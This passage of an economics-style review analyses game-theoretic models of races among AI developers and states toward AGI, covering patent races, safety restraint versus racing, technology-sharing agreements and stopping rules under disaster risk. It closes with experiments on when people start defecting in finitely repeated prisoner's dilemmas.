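2. If A is at most two steps away and B is further back, B can't finish in one turn, and A will finish on the next turn if B gets close. B therefore stands still, and A can take one step at a time.
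3. If both are three or four steps away, the first mover gets within two steps of the finish while its rival is still at least three away. The rival then gives up.
4. If A is three or four steps away and B is five or six, B can't get within two steps in one turn, so it gives up immediately.
5. From five or six steps away, nobody can afford a double step, because the total cost of finishing would be at least 7 points. A lead of one step is then decisive. If A is five steps away and B is six, B can only draw level, and A moves next.

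From more than six steps away, even the slow pace costs more than the prize is worth, so neither developer starts.

Only the eventual winner ever moves, and it rarely takes a double step. It does so from only four of the 36 starting positions when A moves first, and only once in each case. Harris and Vickers reached a similar conclusion in their more general model. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects its behavior, if at all, only in the first stage of the race.

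The winner can go slowly because it would speed up if challenged. Suppose both developers start four steps away and A spends 4 points on a double step. B should give up. If B takes a double step instead, both are two steps away, and A's best reply is to spend another 4 points and finish. A then loses 1.5 points overall, but it would lose 4 by stopping. The threat is credible because A's first 4 points are gone whether it finishes or stops.

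A developer also needs enough money to carry out the threat, even if it never has to spend it. If both start three steps away and A moves first, A normally wins by taking three single steps, which use 3 points in total. But if B takes a step after A's first one, A has to reply with a double step, which brings its total to 5 points. If A couldn't spend more than 3 points, B would win.

### How large a lead is enough

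The lead needed to make a rival give up depends on the prize. Suppose developers can also take three steps in one turn for 9 points or four steps for 16. With a prize of 6.5 points, these options change nothing, because both use more points than the prize is worth. With a prize of 20.5 points, a developer four steps from the finish can get there in one turn and still come out ahead.

The possible distances from the finish line then fall into bands. If both developers are in the same band, whoever moves first wins. If they are in different bands, the one in the nearer band wins and the other gives up.

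| Prize | Bands of distance from the finish |
|---|---|
| 6.5 | 1–2, 3–4, 5, 6 |
| 20.5 | 1–4, 5–8, 9–11, 12–14, 15–16, 17–18, 19, 20 |

These bands illustrate a theorem in Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), which includes his work with Harris. Each band ends at the greatest distance from which a player can reach the previous band in one turn and still cover the total cost of finishing.

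With the larger prize, a one-step lead settles the race when the developers are 19 and 20 steps from the finish, but even a three-step lead may not be enough when they are close to it. A developer with only a few steps left can afford to sprint, while one with a long way to go can't, because finishing even at a slow pace would use up nearly the whole prize.

A larger prize can therefore keep a player who is behind in the race. Suppose A is one step from the finish, B is four steps from it, and it is B's turn. B gives up if the prize is 6.5 points, but if the prize is 20.5 points, B spends 16 points and wins.

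The players may also value the prize differently. If the prize is worth 20.5 points to A and only 6.5 to B, A wins from eight steps away even if B is only five steps away. B gives up because A would outrun it, and A can then finish at the slow pace. Similarly, a government that regards AGI as a decisive prize might deter a rival that has more advanced technology but regards AGI as an ordinary product. Vickers adds that patience and efficiency matter.

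### Rivals who can leapfrog

In these examples, a laggard gives up because it is certain to lose. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when such certainty is justified. In the paper, an arbitrarily small head start can keep rivals out, but this depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. The paper measures a firm's position by its expected time until discovery, so a firm with a promising new method could take the lead even if it had done less work.

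A large, decisive prize can make one laggard keep going and another give up, depending on whether they can still leapfrog the leader. Suppose another round of research costs a laggard $1 million and raises its chance of winning by 1 percentage point. It will do the research if the prize is worth more than $100 million. If the research can't improve its chances at all, no prize is large enough to justify the expense.

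Chance also makes competition less all-or-nothing. In one of Vickers's models, the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead wins the prize, and players who work harder are more likely to complete a stage soon. Both players work hard while they are close and much less once one takes the lead, but neither stops completely. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows.

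In Vickers's model of a patent race with a fixed number of stages, firms compete hardest when they are close together and have few stages left. Two AI developers that were almost level and close to AGI would be in that position. A developer far behind might ease off, even if it believed just as strongly that the prize was decisive.

The leader won't necessarily be careful after a laggard drops out. In the textbook race, the leader slows down because each step costs more when hurried. If skipping safety work makes development both faster and cheaper, a leader without rivals doesn't have that reason to slow down, although it may still fear an accident.

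### Near and distant supremacy

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which skipping safety work saves both time and money. Two developers must complete W steps to reach "AI supremacy", meaning leadership in some area of AI. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together. In each round, they also share a benefit b in proportion to their speeds.

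A developer that restrains itself pays a safety cost c each round and completes one step. A developer that races pays no safety cost and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1, so it needs only W/s rounds to finish. If it races throughout, a disaster wipes out its earnings with probability r. Racing in only half the rounds halves that risk. There may also be a chance that others detect the racing in a given round, in which case the racer loses that round's benefit.

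Han and colleagues compare developers that always restrain, always race, or play tit-for-tat. They measure success by average payoff per round, so the results depend on how the prize per step, B/W, compares with b. Supremacy is near if B/W is much larger than b and distant if it is much smaller. In their main example, B is 10,000 and b is 4, so B/W equals b when W is 2,500. They illustrate a near prize with 100 steps and a distant one with a million.

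When supremacy is near, the benefits earned each round hardly matter. Two developers that restrain themselves average B/(2W) per round. Two that race finish s times as fast and average sB/(2W) if they avoid disaster. The probability of disaster is r, so joint restraint yields more on average if r is above 1 − 1/s. If racing makes development 50% faster, that threshold is one third.

Restraint spreads only if the risk is much higher. A racer takes the whole prize from a developer that restrains itself. In a population split evenly between the two, a racer wins on average three quarters of a prize per race and a restrainer one quarter. The racer also finishes s times as fast but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − r. Restraint therefore does better only if 3s(1 − r) < 1, or r > 1 − 1/(3s), which is about 78% in the example. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, racing spreads even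 though both developers would be better off restraining themselves.

The next table shows the minimum risk for each condition when s is 1.5, b is 4, c is 1 and nobody detects racing.

| Condition | Near supremacy | Distant supremacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint restraint pays more than joint racing** | 1 − 1/s = 33% | 2c/b = 50% |
| **Tit-for-tat spreads more easily than racing** | 1 − 1/(3s) = 78% | c/b = 25% |
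| **Constant restraint spreads more easily than racing** | 1 − 1/(3s) = 78% | 64% |

Retaliation makes no difference when supremacy is near. A racer gets ahead of a tit-for-tat player in the first round and keeps the lead, because the tit-for-tat player only matches its speed afterward. When supremacy is distant, the prize matters little, and a racer can exploit a tit-for-tat player for only one round out of many. Restraint then spreads at a risk of 25% with retaliation, compared with 64% without it.

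Detection also helps restraint spread only when the prize is distant. Even constant restraint then spreads at any level of risk if racers have a 50% chance of being detected in each round. When the prize is near, detection doesn't change the thresholds, because one round's benefit is tiny compared with the prize.

When the prize is near, more competitors make the race more dangerous. With five developers, restraint spreads only if the risk is above 94%, because a single racer can take the prize from everyone else.

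Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking when supremacy is distant and the risk of disaster is between 25% and 50%, because tit-for-tat then spreads even though the developers would earn more if they all raced. But this treats the developers' average earnings as society's welfare, so a 40% chance of disaster counts only as earnings that a developer might lose.

In an extension, a racer's disaster also wipes out its rival's earnings. The near thresholds do not change, since a restrainer facing a racer would have lost the prize anyway. In the distant case, the threshold for tit-for-tat rises from 25% to 50%, because restraint gives less protection if the rival's accident can ruin both. People outside the race still don't count. (Shared danger has a larger role in Fudenberg and Koh's models of races that can end in disaster for everyone.)

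The 33% threshold depends on another debatable choice, averaging payoffs per round. Two racers split the same prize as two restrainers but get it sooner, so their average is higher. If total payoffs mattered instead, any risk would make joint racing worse than joint restraint when supremacy is near. Restraint would spread only above a risk of two thirds, so individual and joint interests would conflict at every risk below that.

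### Imitation in place of backward induction

Han and colleagues simulate 100 players who don't reason backward from step W, but sometimes compare their own success with another player's and copy that player's strategy. Copying is more likely when the other player's advantage is bigger. In the main example, a player has about a 73% chance of copying someone who averages 10 points more per round. Players also occasionally try a different strategy at random.

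Players who imitate others choose strategies that have done well instead of reasoning ahead. They don't need to know that their rivals are rational, or even how many rounds remain. Restraint can therefore survive in a race of known length, where backward induction would rule it out.

But this result depends partly on which strategies the model includes. It has no player who follows tit-for-tat until the last round and then races. Such a player would finish just ahead of an ordinary tit-for-tat player and take the whole prize, so others would start to copy it. A player who raced one round earlier could then beat the new strategy, and so on. Restraint could thus unravel through imitation too, but only over many races, as players learned to abandon it earlier and earlier.

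Developers can't learn that way when the prize is decisive, because there is only one race. They could still imitate what worked in earlier technology races, but those lessons may not apply if the earlier prizes were not decisive. Experiments can test how people and language models behave as the end approaches when they get only a few races.

### When nobody knows where the finish line is

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that Han and colleagues' approach leaves out strategic choice and relies on natural selection to weed out unsafe developers. They also criticize the many models of arms and technology races that have a single decision and a known endpoint. Real competition lasts for an unknown time that depends partly on what the rivals do. A model with a single decision can't show whether a threat to resume racing would hold an agreement together.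 Standard repeated games can show this, but they leave out the knowledge that rivals accumulate.

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states decide in each period whether to fund research, which produces a discovery with some probability. Each discovery that is new to both states has a constant probability θ of being transformative AI, which ends the race. Neither state therefore knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

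How long the race lasts still depends on the states' own research, and if neither does any, transformative AI never arrives. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the chance of a discovery is 40% per period and θ is 10%. A state researching alone then has a 4% chance of reaching transformative AI in each period and can expect to wait 25 periods. If two states start level and both keep doing research, the expected wait falls only to about 22 periods, because once one pulls ahead, the other is only rediscovering what the leader already knows and does not shorten the wait until it catches up.

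If there is no agreement and ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, a laggard quits once it falls far enough behind, as in Harris and Vickers's race. When the benefits are large, it keeps doing research however slim its chance of winning, because the discoveries alone justify the research.

The leader may be able to persuade the laggard to hold back by sharing technology with it. Under the agreement that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one. The gap between them therefore stays the same, and either side can punish a breach by returning to the race permanently. The leader does not slow down, but fewer accidents happen because only one state is trying out new technology.

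In the same numerical example, both states accept this agreement if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

High stakes can make such an agreement easier to reach. In the example, a state that loses the race is 4 points worse off per period. When Stafford and Trager reduce that loss to 1 point, the agreement fails whatever the gap between the leader and its rival, because the leader has less to fear from a race. A decisive prize can therefore give a leader a reason to bargain with a rival close enough to threaten it.

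If the leader pays the laggard in money instead, the agreement can unravel even though nobody knows when the race will end. Suppose a laggard would give up for good once it was five discoveries behind. The leader could then stop paying without setting off a race. A laggard four behind foresees this and starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and stops paying when the gap is three. The same reasoning applies to smaller gaps, until neither side would accept the agreement in the first place.

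This is endgame unraveling with a widening gap in place of a last round. It happens when discoveries come quickly, because the laggard can predict fairly well when the payments will stop. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last so long that the laggard prefers to keep taking them. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to return to the race.

Stafford and Trager compare the technology agreement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology only after other countries objected to their draft. According to a 1958 US estimate, several of those countries could develop nuclear weapons within a decade. This supports the idea that offering technology can persuade a laggard to hold back. It is weaker evidence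 about agreements made before a decisive breakthrough, because the leading powers already had the bomb.

The technology agreement becomes harder to sustain as the race nears its end. Stafford and Trager find that it can prevent a race if θ is low enough that transformative AI will probably take many more discoveries. Even if the leader can't detect secret research, the laggard may have no reason to cheat while the prize is far away, since it would have to pay for a long period of research and might cause an accident that revealed the cheating. Secret research becomes more tempting when the prize is likely to come soon.

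But in the model, θ never changes during a race, so the rivals can't tell when the end is near. Stafford and Trager defend this assumption for the near term, when nobody knows exactly which steps lead to transformative AI. They think information about a rival's progress is more likely to help under those conditions, because it lets each side enforce an agreement. If developers later learned exactly what remained to be done, the race would have a visible finish line, and each developer could work out whether a sprint would win it.

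## Fudenberg and Koh's models of races that can end in disaster for everyone

In most of the models so far, reasoning backward from the end of a race leads competitors to abandon restraint or leads the one who is behind to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, it leads both firms to stop.

Two firms start at the same level of technology and advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A firm that has stopped keeps earning money from the technology it has built, but it earns less as its rival advances further.

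Development can also cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's position. It is expressed as a *hazard rate*, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate never falls as the leading position advances, but it drops to zero once both firms have stopped, because the risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it. Fudenberg and Koh compare this risk to that of crossing an unknown threshold beyond which AI might rapidly improve itself or enable someone to build a deadly pathogen.

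### When a firm stops if its rival already has

Suppose A has stopped and B is deciding whether to continue for another month. The extra month would raise B's profits permanently by 3% but carry a 2% chance of disaster. B would gain 3% of the value of its future profits and lose 2% of it on average, so it continues. If the chance of disaster were 4%, B would stop. B's discount rate doesn't matter, because the gain and the loss are both shares of the same future profits.

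A firm whose rival has stopped therefore goes on while its profit growth exceeds the hazard rate. Let k(x, y) be the proportional rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress when it is at level x and its rival is at y, and let λ(x) be the hazard rate at level x. The ceiling in Fudenberg and Koh's model is the lowest level t at which

k(t, t) ≤ λ(t).

This is the point where a firm that is level with its rival would stop even if it expected the rival to go no further. That expectation is optimistic, because the firm would make less profit if the rival kept going.

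### Why neither firm passes the ceiling

The proof starts with the last firm still racing.

1. Suppose B reaches the ceiling after A has stopped there or earlier. B's profit growth no longer exceeds the hazard, and going further would only make the comparison worse, so B stops at once.
2. Now suppose both firms reach the ceiling and neither has stopped. If A stops, B sees it and, by step 1, stops too. A then keeps the profits of a firm level with its rival, and the danger is over.
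3. If A goes on instead, the best it can hope for is that B stays at the ceiling. Even then, A would do worse than by stopping, because the hazard outweighs its profit growth. If B also goes on, A does worse still.
4. A therefore stops at the ceiling, and so does B.

Unlike in the two-round prisoner's dilemma, A can count on B to stop later, because that will be B's own best choice. The argument works for any number of firms, since each one that stops leaves fewer racing, until only one is left, and it prefers to stop.

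The proof assumes that a more advanced rival does not reduce the proportional gain in profits from a firm's own progress, and that this gain eventually falls below the hazard. If the hazard stays below this gain forever, there is no ceiling, and the proof does not show that the firms stop.

### How far the frontier goes

The frontier also has a floor, the lowest level at which k(t, 0) ≤ λ(t), where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. The last firm to stop faces a rival at or beyond the starting point, so it has at least as much reason to continue and would not stop below the floor. The firms would not both stop together below the floor either, because each would gain by continuing once the other had stopped.

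Between these limits, there are two kinds of equilibrium. Both firms may stop together at the ceiling, or they may stop at different points below it. The firm that stops first accepts lower profits because stopping early reduces what its rival gains from going further, so the rival stops sooner than it otherwise would.

An example in *Racing to Ruin* shows how rivalry changes the limits. With market share held fixed, each firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.3 with its own technology. The parameter γ measures how strongly a firm's market share depends on its lead. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The chances of disaster in the table follow from those hazard rates.

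| Sensitivity to a lead (γ) | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the floor | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 4.68 | 36% | 94% |

If the firms could choose a shared stopping point, they would choose 1.01 in every row, because advancing together leaves each with half the market. When γ is 1, there is an equilibrium in which both stop at 3.47, where the chance of disaster is 78%, compared with 22% at 1.01. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that firms can coordinate perfectly on stopping and still stop far too late by their own standards. The model leaves out losses to people outside the two firms, who would presumably want them to stop even earlier.

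The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the danger ends when development stops. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard remain at the highest level the firms have reached. In that case, stopping only prevents the hazard from growing, and the firms compare profit growth with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises and r is the discount rate. With the hazard in the example above, this fraction never reaches 0.4. Profit growth at γ = 1 is 0.8 when the firms are level, so the theorem no longer guarantees that they ever stop. If AI systems remain dangerous after their developers stop improving them, the case for stopping at some later point is much weaker than in the main model.

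### Late news of a stop and the war of attrition

Step 2 of the proof requires B to see immediately that A has stopped. If B finds out only after a random delay, it keeps racing in the meantime, which reduces A's profits and prolongs the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh study this in a race where a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The hazard is constant at 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Since the hazard exceeds profit growth from the beginning, the ceiling is the starting point, and each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did too. If time is measured in years, a firm's expected payoffs, in years of its current profits, are as follows.

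| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| This firm stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |

Stopping first is better than endless racing if the average delay before the rival learns of the stop is less than 15 years. At 15 years, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of learning of the stop before a disaster, but joint safety is worth so much more than racing that the two options are equally good. If the average delay is longer, endless racing is an equilibrium, though not the only one.

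With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, but each would rather stop second, because the second to stop keeps advancing until it learns that the other has stopped, and so ends up with a lead. Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in.

Fast detection keeps this war short. If the average detection delay is a month, stopping second is worth about 0.54 more than stopping first. While both firms wait, each loses value at an initial rate of 7.5 a year, so less than four weeks of waiting would use up that advantage. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that, when detection is fast enough, the frontier passes the ceiling by an expected distance that is at most proportional to the average detection delay.

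Greater danger makes stopping easier to sustain here because it lowers the value of endless racing. If the hazard doubles to 2, stopping first is worthwhile even with an average delay of up to 35 years.

### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has known that the other would stop if it learned that its rival had stopped. Now suppose each thinks the other may be a committed type that never stops. This doubt makes restraint harder because the rival may keep going even after a firm stops, whereas the small chance of a tit-for-tat rival in the 1982 model made restraint easier.

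Fudenberg and Koh distinguish two ways willing firms could still coordinate. Both could stop at an agreed time, but each would be tempted to keep racing until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. Or one could stop first and hope that its rival was willing and would learn about the stop before a disaster happened.

*Trust* here means the probability that the rival is willing to stop. The same example has three zones when the average detection delay is two years.

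- **Low trust, below 8.7%.** Neither way of coordinating works. Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- **Middle trust, from 8.7% to 17.4%.** Willing firms can stop together at once, but endless racing is an equilibrium too, because neither would stop first on its own.
- **High trust, above 17.4%.** A firm would stop first if it expected endless racing, so endless racing is no longer certain in any equilibrium. The probability that two willing firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls with the square of the odds that a rival is willing. At 50% trust, it is about 4.4%.

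The thresholds are low because disaster is so likely in the example. A firm that stops alone gets only 0.44 less than it would by racing to the end, and it could gain almost 9 if both stopped.

### How faster detection can hurt before it helps

Faster detection makes a firm more willing to stop first, because a willing rival will respond sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for confirmation, which undermines an agreement to stop together. The next table holds trust at 8.3% and shows a firm's expected payoff from four plans in the same example.

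| Plan | 4-year average delay | 1-year delay | 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop at the agreed time** | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| **Wait to confirm that the rival has stopped** | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| **Stop first** | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| **Race forever** | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, stopping at the agreed time is better than waiting for confirmation, so an agreement to stop together can work. With a one-year delay, waiting is better, so the agreement fails. Stopping first is still worse than racing forever, so both firms race until disaster. With a three-month delay, stopping first becomes better than racing forever, and the firms can again coordinate to some extent.

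At this level of trust, faster detection starts to do harm when the average delay falls below about 2.3 years, and starts to help when the delay falls below about 0.56 years. Even with a three-month delay, two willing firms could have up to a 56% chance of racing forever. If trust is below about 4.7%, even immediate detection can't get a firm to be the first to stop.

This result is a useful warning about partial transparency, but it has little practical importance in the example. The pattern in which faster detection first hurts and then helps appears only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. If the firms' doubts about each other are accurate, the chance that both are willing to stop is then at most 1.4%, so disaster is nearly certain however well the willing firms coordinate. The range is higher for a less dangerous technology, running from about 53% to 57% with a hazard of 0.55 instead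 of 1. A failure to coordinate would matter much more there, but the range is narrow.

### Pauses that a firm can reverse

AI developers usually discuss slowing down or pausing rather than stopping forever. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written after the head of Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, lets each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time.

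A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, and the hazard may rise as that firm gets further ahead of it. If the firm pauses there, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up. The firms can avoid all risk by *pacing*, or advancing together along the threshold at speed g.

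As before, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard that would make a joint race from the threshold exactly as costly as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. The model then has three regions.

| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | The firms can race forever, but they can't pace together permanently |
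| **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α** | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

These regions apply to *Markov perfect equilibria*, in which firms respond only to their current positions and the safety threshold, not to who broke earlier promises.

The cutoffs reflect the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing from speed 1 to speed g. If both firms slow, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. In the middle region, the danger is large enough to justify slowing together but not alone, so the firms face a trust dilemma. In the lowest region, they face no dilemma because both earn more from racing than from pacing, so greater trust between them would not help society get them to slow down.

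Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle region. They set α at 2, β at 1, the discount rate at 3 and g at 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. One firm is on the safety threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. Per unit of its current profits, the leader gets 0.3448 if it races immediately. If it slows to speed g until its rival catches up, it gets 0.3396 if both then race and 0.3699 if both then pace. The leader therefore does better by slowing down only if it expects its rival to pace with it after catching up.

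In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader decides when to wait for it, and may race for a while first. If the frontier is only a little beyond the threshold when the firms are level, both pause until safety catches up. If the frontier is far beyond the threshold, both race because they would lose too much by waiting. An agreement to pace is therefore more likely to fail if developers delay it until their systems are far ahead of safety.

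Faster safety research favors pacing, because the firms have to slow down less. Suppose profits are the same and the hazard is constant at 0.3 beyond the threshold. Only racing can last when g is 0.5, both racing and pacing are possible when g is 0.8, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium when g is 0.9. If the hazard starts at zero and rises slowly with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

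### What holds in every equilibrium

Firms may also respond to past conduct, as they do under grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing between level firms exactly when both prefer it to joint racing. They also prove that in the lowest region, firms race in every equilibrium if they discount the future heavily enough. The discount rate in the numerical example is 3, but it would have to be above roughly 4.5 to 5, depending on the hazard, for this result to apply.

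Letting firms respond to the past doesn't always make the race safer. Under some conditions in the middle region, firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. This form of cooperation exposes everyone to a danger that pacing would have avoided.

Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the chance of disaster by any given date, which holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. A firm can always secure the payoff from racing. It may be able to secure more by pausing, because its rival then controls the frontier and also wants to avoid disaster. Applying this reasoning repeatedly, from later dates back to earlier ones, raises the payoff each firm can guarantee itself. If early disaster were too likely, at least one firm would get less than this payoff, so no such equilibrium can exist.

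The resulting limit never exceeds the risk from joint racing, but it may be only slightly lower. The proof also requires the discount rate to exceed α and g to exceed one half, so it does not cover the numerical example, in which g is exactly one half.

### Hidden internal capability

In the version of this model where firms see each other's internal systems only once those systems are deployed, Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed delay L during which a new system affects neither profits nor danger.

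A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. Retaliation can't close that lead, so the cheater keeps earning more until the disaster happens. Joint racing is an equilibrium however long the detection delay is. In the middle region, pacing is also an equilibrium if the delay is short enough, provided the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α.

The longest delay that allows pacing is about 0.61 units of time if the hazard beyond the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the profits, discount rate and g are the same as in the example. In that time, a cheater can gain a lead of about 0.30. If the hazard is 0.6, the longest delay is only 0.09, and if it is 1 or more, pacing is possible with any delay. Hidden progress is therefore most damaging when the danger only slightly outweighs the gain from racing.

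Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the firms could reveal progress earlier. Earlier disclosure never hurts in this model, but the model assumes that both firms are known to be profit-seeking, and the harm from faster detection in *Racing to Ruin* came from doubt about whether they were.

### Adding a prize that ends the rivalry

Neither paper includes a decisive prize. The firms earn profits continuously, and a leader never gains the power to remove its rival. The calculations below extend the papers' examples and are not the papers' own results.

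Suppose that in the race from *Racing to Ruin* where profits grow at 0.5 and the hazard is 1, continued development also has a 10% chance per year of delivering a prize. The prize multiplies the winner's profits by seven, reduces the loser's to zero and ends the danger. If both firms race, they are equally likely to win it. For simplicity, each firm chooses once, either to stop now or to race until the prize or disaster arrives.

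| A firm's payoff | Without the prize | With the prize |
|---|---|---|
| **It races and its rival stops** | 1.7 | 11.4 |
| **Both stop** | 10 | 10 |
| **Both race** | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| **It stops and its rival races** | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Without the prize, a firm does best to stop if its rival stops. Adding the prize makes racing the best choice whatever the rival does, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. The backward induction toward restraint fails at step 1, because the last firm racing no longer wants to stop. In this example, any prize that multiplies profits more than sixfold has this effect, even though there is a 91% chance that disaster comes before the prize.

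The result depends on how much of the prize the winner keeps and how dangerous the prize is to pursue. If the winner had to give up half of its gain, it would again prefer to stop once its rival had stopped. A higher hazard would have the same effect, so Katzke and Futerman's claim that danger grows with the prize is relevant to this result too.

A prize also makes small secret leads more valuable in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, suppose racing brings a prize at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time and pacing brings none. If a rival can match any acceleration immediately, both firms have an even chance of winning, and a firm would break away only if the prize were worth about ten times the value of permanent pacing. If the prize goes to whichever firm is ahead, a tiny hidden head start is enough to win it, and a firm would break away for a prize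 worth five times the value of pacing.

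## Experiments with people and language models as the end approaches

In longer games with a known end, people usually begin with restraint and start racing a few rounds before the end, although backward induction implies that they should race from the start. It is less clear whether they would eventually race from the first round with practice, or whether they would behave the same way with a large prize at stake.

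### When people start to race

In 1986, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had 35 people play 25 prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each, changing partners after every game. Experienced players usually held back until shortly before the end, but the round from which both players raced came earlier as they gained more experience. Selten and Stoecker took this as a sign that people were learning to reason backward. In 1993, Andreoni and Miller found the opposite in a series of 20 ten-round games. As their players gained experience, the first player to race did so later.

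Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed how both observations could be right. They reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one with 212 students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games, with a new partner each time. Some knew every game would last four rounds, and others knew every game would last eight.

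The payoffs came in an easier and a more difficult version. On the scale of the running example, where joint restraint earns 3 points and joint racing earns 1, racing alone earned 5 points in the easier version and 9 in the more difficult one. Restraining alone lost about 1.8 and 4.7 points respectively, compared with 0 in the running example.

| Version | Trust needed | Restrained in round one, games 1–15 | Restrained in round one, games 16–30 | Average round of first racing, games 16–30 |
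|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easier, 8 rounds** | 19% | 80% | 88% | 5.3 |
| **More difficult, 8 rounds** | 41% | 49% | 57% | 3.1 |
| **Easier, 4 rounds** | 41% | 49% | 45% | 1.7 |
| **More difficult, 4 rounds** | 100% | 29% | 20% | 1.3 |

The "trust needed" comes from a formula that Embrey and colleagues adapted from research on games without a known end. Suppose a player chooses between grim trigger and always racing, and thinks the rival is using one of the same two strategies. The trust needed is the probability of the rival using grim trigger at which both choices have the same expected payoff. With the running payoffs, it would be only about 8% in an eight-round game.

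Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle versions, one with four rounds and one with eight, would require the same trust. The eight-round game takes twice as many steps of backward reasoning, yet students restrained themselves about equally often in the first round of each. This counts against the idea that people restrain themselves in long games mainly because they can't reason back from a distant end. They seem to respond instead to how much they could gain from restraint and how much they risk by trying it.

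In the eight-round versions, restraint lasted about six rounds during the first five games, so racing was mostly confined to the last two. By the last five games, restraint was falling after four or five rounds, and racing took up the last three or four.

This change may not show in the average round in which somebody first raced. Beginners often race for one round early on and then return to restraint. With practice, most adopt a threshold plan: they restrain until a chosen round, or until the rival races if that happens sooner, and then race in every remaining round. In the new experiment, the share of play fitting such a plan rose from 60% in the first game to 85% in the last. As stray early racing disappeared, the average round of first racing in the easier eight-round version rose from 3.7 to 5.1.

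Meanwhile, the thresholds moved earlier. Among pairs in that version where both players showed restraint in round one, the most common round for the first breach came one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues found similar patterns in Andreoni and Miller's data, where the share of play that fitted a threshold plan rose from 29% to 79%.

Students could move toward the backward-induction outcome without working through the whole argument, by learning to race one round before their usual rivals. In the easier eight-round version, the most profitable plan was to start racing in round seven or eight in the first game, but in round five or six by the last game.

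Unraveling may be very slow. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each student learned from past games and used the estimates to simulate many more games. After 1,000 games of the easier eight-round version, more than 80% of simulated players still restrained themselves in round one, though that share was falling. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%.

Embrey and colleagues tested whether the students or the payoffs caused this difference by simulating how students from the easier eight-round version would play with the more difficult payoffs. In the simulation, restraint fell below 10% within 50 games. A prize that raises the gain from racing alone in every round would make the payoffs more like those of the difficult version, so these results suggest restraint would be less common from the start and disappear faster.

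### Four weeks of daily play

The sessions at New York University lasted about an hour and a half, so researchers had to simulate how the students would behave after much longer practice. Mao and colleagues (2017) observed behavior after long practice directly. They recruited 113 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. On 20 weekdays in August 2015, participants played up to 20 ten-round games a day with randomly assigned partners. The 94 who completed the experiment played an average of 375 games each.

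On the first day, more than 80% of players restrained themselves in round one. Over the following days, they raced more often in rounds nine and ten, as Mao and colleagues had expected from earlier experiments. But after about a week, the round in which players first raced no longer changed detectably from day to day. Players who were willing to race first then started in round 8.2 on average, so most racing happened in the last three rounds.

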